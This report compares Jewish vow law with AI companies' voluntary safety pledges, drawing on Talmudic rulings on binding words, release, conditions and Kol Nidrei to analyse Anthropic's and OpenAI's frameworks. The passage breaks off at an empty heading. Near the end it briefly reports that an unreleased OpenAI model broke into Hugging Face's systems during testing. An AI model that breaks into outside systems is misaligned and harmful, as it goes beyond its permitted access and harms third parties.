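# Jewish vow law as a model for AI companies' safety pledges

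## Vows in Jewish law and safety pledges by AI companies

Jewish law has detailed rules for people who bind themselves by their own words. Someone who declares a food off limits, or swears to do something next week, takes on a new religious duty. Over some two thousand years, rabbis have worked out which words create such a duty, how long it lasts and who can lift it. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have recently begun to bind themselves too, by publishing safety pledges. These are public statements of what a company will or will not do for safety, whether or not any law enforces them. Some companies have since rewritten or dropped their pledges. In 2026, for example, Anthropic gave up a promise to pause.

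A person who makes a vow and a company that makes a safety pledge both expect to be tempted later and want to commit now to resisting. A heavy drinker knows that the evening will be harder than the morning, and a company knows that a rival's release or an impatient investor may make caution look expensive. But either promise may turn out to be a mistake, and a commitment strong enough to withstand temptation will also hold when there are good reasons to break it.

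Comparing vows to AI companies' safety pledges is an analogy and has no standing in Jewish law. A vow is a religious act by a person, while a pledge is a corporate statement. No rabbi was asked to rule on a pledge for this report.

### The trouble with binding oneself

In economics, a commitment device is an arrangement by which people limit their own later choices so that they carry out a present plan. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) gives the example of a runner named Rachel, who signs a contract before a ten-mile training session to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. At the start, she believes that the benefit of running exceeds its cost. She signs because she expects to believe the opposite once she is out on the road.

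The contract helps Rachel only if two conditions hold. First, the penalty has to be large enough to keep her running (B₁ + 1,000 > C₁); otherwise she walks and also loses the money. Second, the early Rachel has to be right that running is worth it (B > C). If she has forgotten how much a long run hurts, the contract pushes her to finish one she should have cut short. Her choices alone don't show whether the earlier or the later Rachel was right. Bryan and colleagues remark that economists rarely discuss this second kind of failure. Rabbis discussed it at great length because people came to them with vows they regretted, and that is the best reason to think vow law can help people who draft pledges.

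An AI company could be in a position like Rachel's. Before a powerful model exists, the company judges that holding it back would be worth the lost revenue. Once the model exists, the company knows far more about what it can do, but has worse motives because far more money is at stake.

In *On the Rationality of Vow-Making*, the philosopher Liberman uses "vow" for a resolution with no excusing conditions at all, and asks how making one could be rational when circumstances may change. Liberman proposes that it is rational only if the vow implicitly depends on a role or an identification that the person can leave. For example, someone who made a religious vow of abstinence as a teenager and later loses her faith need not keep it. Jewish law instead has a procedure called release (*hatarah*), in which a sage or three lay people undo a vow or oath at the request of the person bound by it. This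 procedure looks more useful for a company, since an AI developer is unlikely to stop being one just to get out of a pledge.

### Vow, oath and nazirite

The governing verse is Numbers 30:3 (30:2 in many English Bibles). Under it, a man who makes a vow to God or takes an oath "must not break his word but must do everything he said" (translation used in Schiffman 2019, *Pre-Commitment Devices*). Moses Maimonides, the 12th-century jurist and philosopher, counts two commandments here, a positive one to carry out what one has uttered and a negative one not to desecrate one's word.

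A vow (*neder*) is a spoken declaration that makes a thing forbidden to the speaker. In *The Laws of Vows*, a part of his legal code, Maimonides gives the example of someone who declares the produce of a certain country forbidden to him for 30 days. From that moment he may not have it, although he has sworn nothing and has not mentioned God. (Maimonides also counts promises of Temple offerings as vows, but treats them elsewhere.)

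An oath (*shevuah*) is a sworn commitment to do or not do something. Maimonides' examples in *Mishneh Torah, Oaths 1* (Sefaria) include swearing to eat, swearing not to eat, and swearing not to throw a stone into the sea. The act must be within the speaker's power, so someone who swears to go three days and nights without sleep has sworn in vain from the start.

A vow puts a prohibition on a thing, while an oath binds the person. Jewish Virtual Library's *Vows & Vowing*, an encyclopaedia article by Louis Isaac Rabinowitz, describes the distinction as largely technical but far-reaching in practice. One consequence is that a vow must apply to something tangible. Joseph Caro, the 16th-century codifier whose rulings Sefaria's *Powerful Words* collects in English, holds that a man who vows that his talking with a neighbour is forbidden has made no vow, because talk is not tangible. If he instead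 declares his mouth forbidden for talking with the neighbour, the vow binds. An oath not to talk to the neighbour binds without such wording.

Most company pledges resemble oaths, because the company promises to test, report or hold back. A pledge that puts a particular model off limits until certain safeguards exist is closer to a vow.

A nazirite is someone who has vowed to abstain from wine, haircuts and contact with the dead for a period. The speaker chooses whether to make the vow, but the law sets its terms, so a person who says "I am a nazirite" takes on all the bans without listing them. Maimonides, in *The Laws of a Nazarite Vow*, takes each ban from the Bible, which also forbids the nazirite other products of the grapevine.

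### The texts and their authority

The Bible ranks highest among the sources of Jewish law but contains little on vows. Numbers 30 sets out the duty to keep one's word and the rules of annulment (*hafarah*), the power of a father or husband to cancel a woman's vow on his own initiative, but it has no explicit provision for release. The rabbis of the Mishnah, a collection of legal teachings that Judah ha-Nasi edited around 200 CE, acknowledged that the rules of release "hover in the air and have nothing to support them", in Rabinowitz's translation, but developed them anyway. The Mishnah has an eleven-chapter tractate on vows, called Nedarim, and separate tractates on nazirites and oaths.

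Rabbis in Babylonia spent the next several centuries analysing the Mishnah, and their discussions became the Babylonian Talmud by about the 6th century. Its treatment of Nedarim fills 91 leaves, which scholars cite by number and side, so "Nedarim 8a" means the front of leaf 8. Much of the Talmud is argument, some of it unresolved, and later jurists wrote codes to state the law that followed. Maimonides completed his, the *Mishneh Torah*, in Egypt in the late 12th century, and Caro published the *Shulchan Aruch* in 1565. Laws of Religion's *Shulchan Aruch*, a page on a private reference site, describes Caro's code as the most authoritative. Caro wrote from the Sephardic tradition of Spain and the Mediterranean, and printed editions include notes by Moses Isserles, who wrote from the Ashkenazi tradition of central and eastern Europe. A rabbi can in principle still argue from the Talmud against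 a code, but most rulings begin with Caro and Isserles.

Jurists also separate biblical law from the rules that rabbis added to it. Biblical law does not bind the man who vowed not to talk to his neighbour, but Caro writes that rabbinic law still requires him to seek release. Someone drafting a safety pledge may likewise need to ask at which level it binds, as well as whether it does.

### Whether one should vow at all

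The rabbis disagreed about whether vowing was a good idea. In Ecclesiastes 5, the Preacher warns that it is better not to vow than to make a vow and not keep it. In the 2nd century, Rabbi Judah took this to mean that it is best to make a vow and keep it, while Rabbi Meir concluded that it is best never to vow. Rabinowitz judges that the weight of opinion, especially in the Talmud, favors Meir's view.

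The case in favour appears at Nedarim 8a, available in English on Sefaria. The rabbis there derive from a verse in Psalms that a person may swear to fulfil a commandment. The objection is that every Jew has been under oath to keep the commandments since the revelation at Mount Sinai, and one oath cannot take effect on top of another. The reply is that people may swear to motivate themselves.

Rav Giddel, quoting his teacher Rav, adds a harder case: someone who says "I will rise early and study this chapter" has made a great vow to God. Study is already a duty, but the rabbis explain that a person can meet the minimum by reciting the Shema, a short set of biblical passages, each morning and evening. The promised chapter goes beyond that minimum, so the oath creates a new obligation. Commentators disagree about oaths that only repeat a duty. According to Ohr Somayach's *Nedarim 2-8*, a study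 guide from a Jerusalem yeshiva, the commentator known as the Maharsha held that such an oath is permitted but not binding, while medieval authorities differed over whether it binds and how far.

The distinction applies fairly well to company pledges. A company takes on a new obligation when it promises to test more than the law requires, but not when it promises to obey the law, although that promise may strengthen its resolve.

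The 3rd-century rabbi Samuel, however, says at *Nedarim 22*, "Even when one fulfils his vow he is called wicked." Rabbi Natan, quoted in Hadran's *Nedarim 22*, compares making a vow to building a private altar outside the Temple, which biblical law forbids, and keeping the vow to sacrificing on that altar. On this view, keeping the vow makes matters worse. The Mishnah reflects the same opinion. Someone who takes on an obligation "like the vows of the wicked" is bound by it, but the phrase "like the vows of the virtuous" has no effect because, as Sefaria's translation explains, virtuous people do not generally vow.

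Caro sides mostly with the critics. He tells readers not to get used to vowing and prefers release from ordinary vows to fulfilling them, but he makes an exception for vows meant to break bad habits. He applies the warning to charity too, saying that people should give at once if they have the money and add the words "without a vow" if they must promise. Maimonides praises a glutton who vows off meat for a year or two, but then advises people to abstain without vowing from what they should avoid. Rabbis also disagreed about the nazirite. Some admired the extra piety, while others objected to the refusal of permitted pleasures. Rabbi Sacks Legacy, which publishes the writings of the British chief rabbi Jonathan Sacks, notes that Maimonides seems to take both sides.

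Vowing has almost vanished from Jewish practice. Rabinowitz notes a remnant in the synagogue, where the formula for announcing a donation still describes the donor as having vowed. Schiffman relays the view of Eliyahu Dessler, a 20th-century moralist, that people in biblical times held oaths in such awe that the thought of breaking one was enough to make them comply. By the time of the Talmudic rabbis that awe had faded, and people who swore and still failed committed two sins instead of one. Dessler advised finding substitutes for vows. Someone who struggles to study, for instance, can agree to teach a class.

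This account is a moralist's, not a historian's, but it fits the economics of commitment. Bryan and colleagues distinguish hard commitments, which carry real penalties or rewards, from soft ones, which carry only a psychological penalty. An oath that nobody fears to break is therefore a very soft commitment.

### What AI companies pledge

The most developed pledges are company frameworks, standing documents that set out how a company will handle dangerous capabilities as its models improve. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, in September 2023 and has revised it often since. By September 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had relatively detailed frameworks, according to Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The core of such a framework is the if-then commitment, a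 pledge to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, once a stated trigger is reached. For example, a company might pledge that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it can block that use. Such commitments are attractive because people who disagree about how near the danger is can still agree on what to do if it arrives.

Companies also sign joint declarations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them pledged to publish frameworks of this sort by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each signer accepted terms set out in advance, as in the nazirite vow, but could choose most of its own thresholds.

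Companies also make one-off pledges on single issues. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Promises like this are easy to lose track of because they sit in blog posts and interviews. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments* announces a page that collects them, and argues that a company with a good plan should generally publish it, partly because publishing makes the company more likely to follow through.

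That is how a commitment device works, though many pledges would not meet the strict definition. Bryan and colleagues exclude any arrangement with a strategic purpose toward other people, and companies plainly write pledges with regulators, customers, recruits and rivals in mind. A pledge can both restrain its maker and impress an audience, and outsiders have trouble telling how much it does of each. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism, and says the value of these commitments lies less in the promises themselves than in how they fit with the other ways that industry and government keep people safe.

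Schiffman treats the biblical oath as a commitment device but does not mention AI. Wolkenfeld (2025), in *Digital resolutions*, applies Kol Nidrei, the declaration disowning vows that opens Yom Kippur, to AI habits that people have slid into, such as letting ChatGPT write their dull emails. Dropping such a habit mostly concerns the person who had it, but a company's safety pledge concerns people outside the company, some of whom may have relied on it.

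## Which words bind, and how a speaker can avoid being bound

A vow forbids whatever its words cover, so the rabbis had to decide how to read them. They ruled that a word in a vow means what people in the speaker's time and place ordinarily mean by it, even if the Bible uses it differently.

Chapter 6 of Mishnah Nedarim applies the rule to food. The majority allows someone who has vowed not to have milk to have whey, the liquid left over from cheesemaking, but Rabbi Yose forbids it. The Talmud traces the disagreement to local usage (Nedarim 52b). The majority lived where people called whey just "whey", while Rabbi Yose's neighbours called it "whey of milk", so they understood a vow about milk to include whey.

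The same chapter allows someone who has vowed not to eat cooked food to eat roast meat. Rabbi Josiah disagreed, citing a verse in Chronicles in which people "cook" the Passover lamb over fire. The rabbis at Nedarim 49a conclude that he too interpreted vows by common speech, not biblical usage, but that people where he lived also called roast meat "cooked."

In the next chapter, Rabbi Akiva and his colleagues disagreed about whether a vow not to eat vegetables covers gourds. Both sides used the same practical test, in which a man sends an agent to buy vegetables and the agent finds only gourds. The colleagues said the agent would come back and report this, which they took as proof that gourds are not vegetables. Akiva drew the opposite conclusion, because the agent thought gourds close enough to vegetables to mention, and no agent would come back to report that he had found only beans.

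A private meaning does not help the speaker. Maimonides discusses a man who swears that he saw a camel flying through the sky and then explains that he had seen a huge bird and called it a camel because of its size. The explanation fails because nobody else uses the word that way. Where a word has two current senses, the Mishnah lets the speaker's intended meaning decide. Someone who declares a food to be like a *herem*, a devoted thing, is bound if he meant property devoted to the Temple and free if he meant property devoted to the priests. If he gives no explanation, the vow binds. Rabbi Meir was stricter with a man who claimed to have meant a fishing net, which is the same word in Hebrew, and would penalise him if he came to ask for release.

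### Four kinds of vow that never bind

The speaker must also mean the vow. The Mishnah lists four kinds of vow that fail this requirement and need no release: those made in bargaining, in exaggeration, by mistake and under duress.

OU Torah's *Urging Vows* explains the first with a seller who vows to forgo any benefit from his goods if he sells them for less than four coins. The buyer vows not to pay more than two. Both expect to settle somewhere in between and use the vows only to urge each other on. Commentators give two reasons why the seller may then accept three. The simpler one is that a vow binds only if mouth and heart agree. The law normally presumes that they do, but everyone knows that hagglers don't mean such vows literally. Other commentators hold that the vow is valid but means only that the seller will not go as low as two, so selling at that price would break it.

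A company might say that its promise to pause was an opening bid, meant to draw rivals or lawmakers toward a compromise. The seller's excuse would not cover that promise, because buyers know the custom and discount the seller's vow, whereas the public has no settled custom of discounting safety pledges. On the second explanation, even an opening bid binds the speaker to a minimum.

Maimonides illustrates the other three kinds in a chapter on oaths that Sefaria publishes in English. A traveller swears that he saw a wall as high as the heavens, or an army as vast as the Israelites who left Egypt. He is exempt because he meant to convey size, not to give a measurement. Company documents make similar claims. Anthropic writes that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, and few readers will try to measure that lead.

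A vow based on a mistake does not bind. An example is a husband who vows that his wife will have no benefit from him because she stole his purse, and then learns that she did not. The Mishnah adds a harder case, in which only part of the vow rests on a mistake. A man sees people eating his figs, declares the figs forbidden to them, and then notices his father and brothers in the group. The school of Shammai lifts the ban only for his relatives. The school of Hillel lifts it for everyone, because a vow that fails in part fails altogether.

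Anthropic faced a similar problem in October 2024. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy had required stronger safeguards at a certain level of autonomous capability, but the company had come to believe that this level did not need them. It made that level a checkpoint for further testing instead and kept a policy in place. This is closer to Shammai's approach, and it suits a long document better than Hillel's, under which one wrong threshold could void all the others.

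An oath sworn under duress to a robber, a would-be murderer or a tax collector does not bind. Maimonides requires the speaker to have a harmless meaning in mind as he swears. Someone forced to swear off meat, for example, can mean only pork, or only today. Unspoken thoughts normally count for nothing, but he can rely on them here because he dares not say them aloud. The tax collector must be one who appointed himself or who takes more than the king's fixed rate, so lawful pressure from a government would not qualify.

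Under Jewish vow law, market pressure would not count as duress for an AI company that broke a safety pledge. Maimonides considers a man who swears not to eat a loaf, suffers without it, and eats it because he believes his discomfort makes this permissible. The man owes no sacrifice, but Maimonides classes him as having transgressed in error, not under duress. An AI company that loses customers to a less careful rival is in much the same position.

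### Oaths beyond the speaker's power

Some oaths do not bind because nobody could keep them. In *The Laws of Oaths*, Maimonides lists four kinds of oath taken in vain: swearing to an obvious falsehood, such as that a marble pillar is gold; swearing to something nobody doubts, such as that a stone is a stone; swearing to break a commandment; and swearing to do the impossible. His examples of the last are oaths to go three days without sleep and seven days without food. Someone who swears to go three days without sleep may sleep whenever he likes, but if he swore knowingly, he is liable to a flogging at once.

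A company that promised that nobody would ever get around its safeguards would be promising something beyond its power, like a person who swears to stay awake. Anthropic avoids this in its current RSP by saying that it expects to keep meeting its standard for weapons-related misuse but cannot guarantee it when attackers keep adapting. Promises to test, report or delay a release do not have this problem.

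Oaths about what other people will do are also defective. A man who swears that someone else will not go on a business trip cannot make it true, even if that person is his son. Maimonides would have the man flogged for disobedience. He would not have him flogged for a vain oath, because the other person might still comply. The other person deserves praise for complying, but has no duty to unless he answered "Amen" to the oath. The rule changes when the oath concerns the speaker's own property. If Reuben swears that Simon will not enter Reuben's house, and Simon goes in without Reuben's knowledge, Simon is liable and Reuben is not.

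Anthropic gives a related reason for having narrowed its promises in 2026. Because the overall danger from AI depends on many developers, the company says it cannot commit on its own to its recommendations for the whole industry. Vow law supports part of this, since Anthropic cannot swear to what its competitors will do. But it has the power to hold back its own models, just as Reuben has power over his house. Anthropic argues against promising to do so because a lone pause might let the least careful developers set the pace. That would make the promise unwise, but under vow law an unwise vow is binding until someone releases it.

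### Disclaimers made in advance

The Talmud also describes a way to cancel vows in advance. According to Nedarim 23b, a person who wants none of his vows in the coming year to stand should declare on Rosh Hashanah, the Jewish New Year, that any vow he makes in future is void. The text adds "provided that he remembers at the time of the vow", which puzzled the rabbis because someone who remembers the declaration and vows anyway seems to want the vow to stand after all.

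Abaye, a 4th-century Babylonian rabbi, therefore corrected the text to read "provided that he does not remember". His contemporary Rava kept the wording and applied it to a man who has declared certain vows void, has forgotten which ones, and now makes a vow. If he remembers the declaration and says he is vowing subject to it, the vow is void. If he does not say so, he has overridden the declaration and the vow binds him. On both readings, a person who remembers the declaration and vows without invoking it is bound.

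When a colleague planned to teach the device in a public lecture, Rava objected that the Mishnah was deliberately obscure about it so that people would not treat vows lightly.

Kol Nidrei made the device communal. In the oldest known text, worshippers disowned the vows of the year just ended. In the early 12th century the French rabbi Meir ben Samuel reworded it to cover the year ahead. He reasoned that people cannot release themselves from vows they have already made, but that the Talmud lets them disclaim vows in advance. His son Jacob Tam also tried to put the verbs in the future tense, but many of the old forms survived, and worshippers give them a future meaning. Communities in Germany, northern France and Poland adopted the change, while those in Spain, Rome and Provence kept the old version. Some congregations now recite both.

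Many authorities disliked the whole practice. Amram Gaon, who led a Babylonian academy in the 9th century, called it a foolish custom. Judah ben Barzillai, a Spanish jurist of the 12th century, complained that ignorant people believed it cancelled all their vows and so made new ones carelessly.

The Kol Nidrei declaration covers only obligations that people voluntarily take on toward God and that concern themselves alone. It does not cancel debts, court-imposed oaths, or promises to other people, Jewish or not. Christians nevertheless used it for centuries to slander Jews as people whose word could not be trusted. Yechiel of Paris had to answer the charge before the king and queen of France in 1240. Many states made Jews swear a special, often degrading oath in court. In 1857 the Russian government ordered prayer books to explain the declaration's limits. Calling a company's fine print its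 Kol Nidrei repeats the old mistake, because a safety pledge concerns other people and the declaration would not cancel it.

In everyday speech, a person can attach a disclaimer to the promise itself by adding "without a vow" (*bli neder*), as in "I'll come and help on Sunday, without a vow." The listener hears the promise and the disclaimer together and can decide how far to count on the help.

### How companies word their frameworks

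Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. Its sentences can be sorted into commitments, goals and reservations.

| Type | Wording | What a reader can hold Anthropic to |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." | A published assessment of its models' dangers, on a schedule anyone can check |
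| Commitment | Anthropic will share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees | A number that staff can check more easily than outsiders |
| Goal | Items on its safety roadmap are "not hard commitments but rather public goals" | An open account of hits and misses |
| Goal | Anthropic "will strive" not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it | Effort |
| Reservation | The RSP is "a living document" | Public notice of changes |
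| Reservation | On the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | No promise to act alone |

A sentence's verb is a poor guide to its type. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves a goal from February 2026 that begins "We will establish". The goal was an internal method for finding ways around the company's safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. An ordinary reader who saw only the words "We will establish" would have taken them for a promise, but Anthropic stated only "moderate confidence" of meeting its target date of January 1, 2027. It finished in October, nearly three months early.

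The policy's main table is also unclear about which plans are binding. A footnote calls the column of company plans a summary of "commitments", although Anthropic says that the roadmap, one of the places where it sets out those plans, contains no hard commitments. Under the Mishnah's rule, an unexplained ambiguity is read strictly, so these plans would count as commitments if Anthropic had not explained otherwise in the introduction.

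Anthropic partly follows the rabbis in defining terms by common speech. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. Yet its footnote on that plain meaning mentions threats to human existence and the destabilisation of global systems. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Many people would call that a catastrophe too, so the statute may be closer to common speech than the footnote.

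Common speech can also be too imprecise for a safety pledge. One threshold in the RSP depends on AI doubling the rate of AI progress. If progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, a casual reader might take double the rate to mean multiplying it by 18. Anthropic means two years' progress in one, which multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. An earlier version spoke of compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic reworded it in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the phrase could refer either to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. In July the company revised the threshold again, specifying that it is not crossed if progress holds steady only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. A drafter could usefully apply Akiva's errand here by giving the sentence to an engineer and noting what the engineer has to ask.

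Under the rule in Nedarim 23b, a speaker who remembers an earlier disclaimer but makes a firm promise without invoking it is bound. This is a problem for Anthropic's "living document" reservation, because Anthropic put that general disclaimer at the front, made firm promises further on, and plainly had both in mind when it published them. Anthropic could reply, following Rava, that placing the disclaimer in the same document amounts to invoking it throughout. Anthropic does better where it attaches the reservation to the promise itself, as a speaker does by adding "without a vow". For example, it says that the specifics of its safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons may change, but that the measures will stay at least as robust.

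OpenAI words its main promise more firmly. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company says "We do not deploy" models that reach its "High" capability level until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". In common speech the present tense can state a standing rule, as when a shopkeeper says "we don't sell to minors". But "sufficiently" weakens the promise, because OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient and may reject its safety advisers' recommendation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted when this version came out, criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally not saying how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its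 safety framework* (2025) reported.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting that version of the framework, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Another, Astra, was approaching the framework's highest threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI continued to apply the old text in the meantime. Its *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, found that Astra had reached that threshold and said that the model therefore needed stronger safeguards.

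Google DeepMind stated its reservation upfront when it introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It described the document as exploratory and said it expected the framework to change a good deal, and it has since revised it more than once. Readers of the first version had fair warning, though they couldn't tell from the word "exploratory" which parts were most likely to change.

### Whose understanding counts

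For vows, these rules mostly serve to establish what the speaker meant. Common usage is evidence of meaning, hagglers are excused because they don't mean their vows, and a person who used an ambiguous word may explain it afterwards. That makes sense for a duty owed to God, who already knows what the speaker meant. The audience for a company's pledge has only the words, and some people act on them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation, including SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

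The two approaches give different answers about whether Anthropic was bound by its commitment in the early RSP to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post also concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to get past the Sirens. Anthropic was not bound if intent decides, because it had reserved the right to change course, but it was bound if reliance decides, at least to readers who had good reason to form that impression.

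In Jewish law, the meaning of an oath taken in court depends on the audience. Nedarim 25a tells of a debtor who claimed before Rava that he had repaid a loan, and Rava told him to swear to it. The man hid the coins in a hollow cane, asked his creditor to hold it, and swore that he had handed over everything he owed. The furious creditor broke the cane and the money spilled out. Because of such tricks, judges warn the person taking the oath that he swears according to their understanding of the words, not his own.

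A safety pledge resembles the debtor's oath more than a vow about milk, because other people have a stake in what it means. But no court oversees it. Under the current RSP, the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, makes judgment calls on interpretation. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

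## Vows and pledges that depend on a condition

A speaker can make a vow that forbids something only if a certain event happens. An AI company's if-then commitments work the same way. Conditions make a promise easier to give, but they leave speakers unsure how to act before they know whether the condition will be met.

### Sleeping today on a promise about tomorrow

A man vows that his eyes may not sleep today if he sleeps tomorrow. He names his eyes because sleep, like talk, is not tangible. Nothing forbids him to sleep tomorrow, but if he sleeps on both days, tomorrow's sleep will fulfil the condition and today's sleep will have broken the vow. The question is whether he may sleep today.

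The Talmud considers a man who vows not to sleep today if he sleeps tomorrow, and records two answers on whether he may sleep today (Nedarim 14b–15a). Rav Judah, quoting his teacher Rav, says he may not, because he might sleep tomorrow. Rav Nahman permits it and sees no need to worry that the man will sleep tomorrow.

Rav Judah is more lenient if the man reverses the vow and forbids himself sleep tomorrow if he sleeps today. The man may then sleep today, because Rav Judah expects people to be careful about something actually forbidden but lax about a mere condition. If he sleeps today under the reversed vow, he will face a plain prohibition on sleeping tomorrow, whereas under the original vow tomorrow's sleep looks harmless because it would only turn the previous day's sleep into a violation.

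The rabbis test this view against older rulings that seem to contradict it. In one, a man forbids himself a loaf today if he goes to a certain place tomorrow, and the ruling is that if he eats the loaf, he must not go. This seems to assume he may eat it. The defence is that the ruling is worded "if he eats", not "he may eat", so it applies only to a man who has already eaten.

In another, a husband forbids his wife any benefit from him until Passover if she visits her father's house before Sukkot, the festival six months after Passover. The Mishnah says that the ban applies if she goes before Passover, which suggests that she may benefit from him until she goes, even though she could still go in the summer. Rabbi Abba replies that she should refrain either way, but faces a flogging only if she has gone. The rabbis answer every objection, so Rav Judah's view survives, but the older rulings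 fit Rav Nahman's view more naturally.

AI companies can end up in the sleeper's position. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. These reports may describe safeguards it plans "to implement shortly" as well as those already in place. If a report relied on a planned safeguard that was never put in place, Anthropic would already have run the model on a justification that failed. The company promises either to keep its practices in line with the report or to disclose noteworthy changes, but disclosure would not undo the earlier use.

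On Rav Judah's reasoning, the company should wait until the safeguard exists. The reversed vow suggests a less burdensome solution, in which the company could release the model now and pledge to withdraw it on a named date unless the safeguard is working by then. The company would then face a plain prohibition on the later date, when it will be tempted not to follow through.

### Vows with a stated reason

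People often give a reason for a vow without making it a formal condition. In Mishnah Nedarim 9:3, a man vows not to marry a woman because her father is wicked, and the father then dies or repents. Another man vows not to enter a house because it has a bad dog, and the dog dies. Most rabbis would not use a new development to start the process of release from a vow, but Rabbi Meir says that these events only look like new developments.

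Copies of the Mishnah differ on whether his colleagues agreed. The text in *Mishnayos Nedarim Perek 9 Mishnah 3*, which follows the printed editions, has "the Rabbis do not concede to him." The version in the Jerusalem Talmud, which is older than the Babylonian Talmud, has "the Sages agree with him." The Hebrew versions differ by one short word meaning "not". According to a note on Sefaria, many manuscripts of the Mishnah and many early authorities have the Sages agreeing, while the surviving manuscripts of the Babylonian Talmud have them disagreeing. But the Babylonian Talmud's discussion of the passage seems to presuppose that they agreed, so that reading is better supported.

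The Jerusalem Talmud gives two explanations of why the dog's death matters. Samuel thinks that the dog was already dead when the man spoke, so his vow rested on a mistake. Rabbi Eleazar thinks that the man made his vow depend on the reason he gave. The Talmud compares this to a vow to take no benefit from someone as long as he wears black, which no longer applies once he puts on white.

Under Rabbi Eleazar's explanation, the man who made the vow may still need a sage to release him before he enters. Obadiah of Bertinoro, a 15th-century commentator whose notes accompany the text in *Mishnayos Nedarim Perek 9 Mishnah 3*, says that a stated reason is not a full condition, so the vow requires release. But he adds that the Jerusalem Talmud proves the opposite and that Maimonides agreed with it. Maimonides does let the man enter at once, as if he had vowed to stay out "unless the harmful factor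 is removed". The notes on Sefaria interpret the same passage of the Jerusalem Talmud the opposite way, so that a vow ends without a sage only if it includes an explicit "as long as".

The reason for a vow can also narrow it. Maimonides describes a porter who sweats and stinks under a load of wool and swears that he will never have wool on him again. He may still wear a woollen coat, because he was thinking of carrying wool. If he had sworn while wearing an uncomfortable woollen garment, he could carry wool but not wear it. If the speaker gave no reason, a later change in circumstances does not automatically free him. Someone who vowed never to enter a building that has since become a synagogue must seek release from the vow before entering.

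OpenAI gives reasons for its pledges in the same way. Its Preparedness Framework sets out the risk behind each capability threshold. For the highest biological threshold, the risk is that a model could spread the ability to create a new pathogen that might kill millions, with "few available societal safeguards" against it. If better vaccines and detection removed most of that danger, the pledge to halt development at that threshold would lapse on Maimonides' view. On Bertinoro's first view, OpenAI would need someone else's permission to drop it. Bertinoro's view suits a company better, because the state of the world's defences is harder to judge than whether a dog is dead, and OpenAI would be judging it while wanting to finish a model.

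### Conditions that have not yet occurred

Maimonides rules in his laws of oaths that nobody can release a vow or oath before it takes effect. For example, a man might swear in the month of Nisan to eat no meat for thirty days from the start of Iyar, the following month. If he changes his mind, he must wait until Iyar begins to ask for release.

The same rule settles the order in which a sage releases linked oaths. Suppose a man swears not to speak to someone, and then swears that if he ever has that oath released, he will give up wine forever. He cannot seek release from the ban on wine until a sage has released him from the first oath, because the ban does not exist until then.

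A pledge that has not yet been triggered resembles the oath made in Nisan. In February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Under Maimonides' rule, it would have been too early to ask for release from the promise.

The rule makes sense for a person, who learns how burdensome an oath is only once it begins to bind. It would be a bad rule for a company, because the company couldn't ask for release until it had a valuable model waiting and the strongest motive to get out. But early revision also has a drawback, since a company can drop a pledge that has never required it to give anything up.

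### Trigger, measurement and response

An if-then commitment has a trigger, a way to measure whether the trigger has occurred, and a required response. In version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, OpenAI describes a "Critical" level of cyberattack capability. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI runs evaluations to measure this, and its leaders make the final decision. The required response is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

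Astra was the first test of this commitment. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its final finding came more than three weeks later.

OpenAI acted before it was certain. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, lists the steps the company had taken by then in response to Astra and the Hugging Face breach. It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold and begun monitoring all use of Astra with tools. Many other Astra workloads remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

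However, some Astra training continued under the strictest security rules, so development had slowed but not stopped. Whether that satisfied the commitment depends on the word "specified". OpenAI wrote that it had defined stronger security requirements and started to put them in place. If those requirements met the Critical standard, the literal wording no longer required a halt, even though OpenAI had not finished putting them in place. Most readers would probably expect a halt to last until the safeguards were working. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

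### When rivals go ahead

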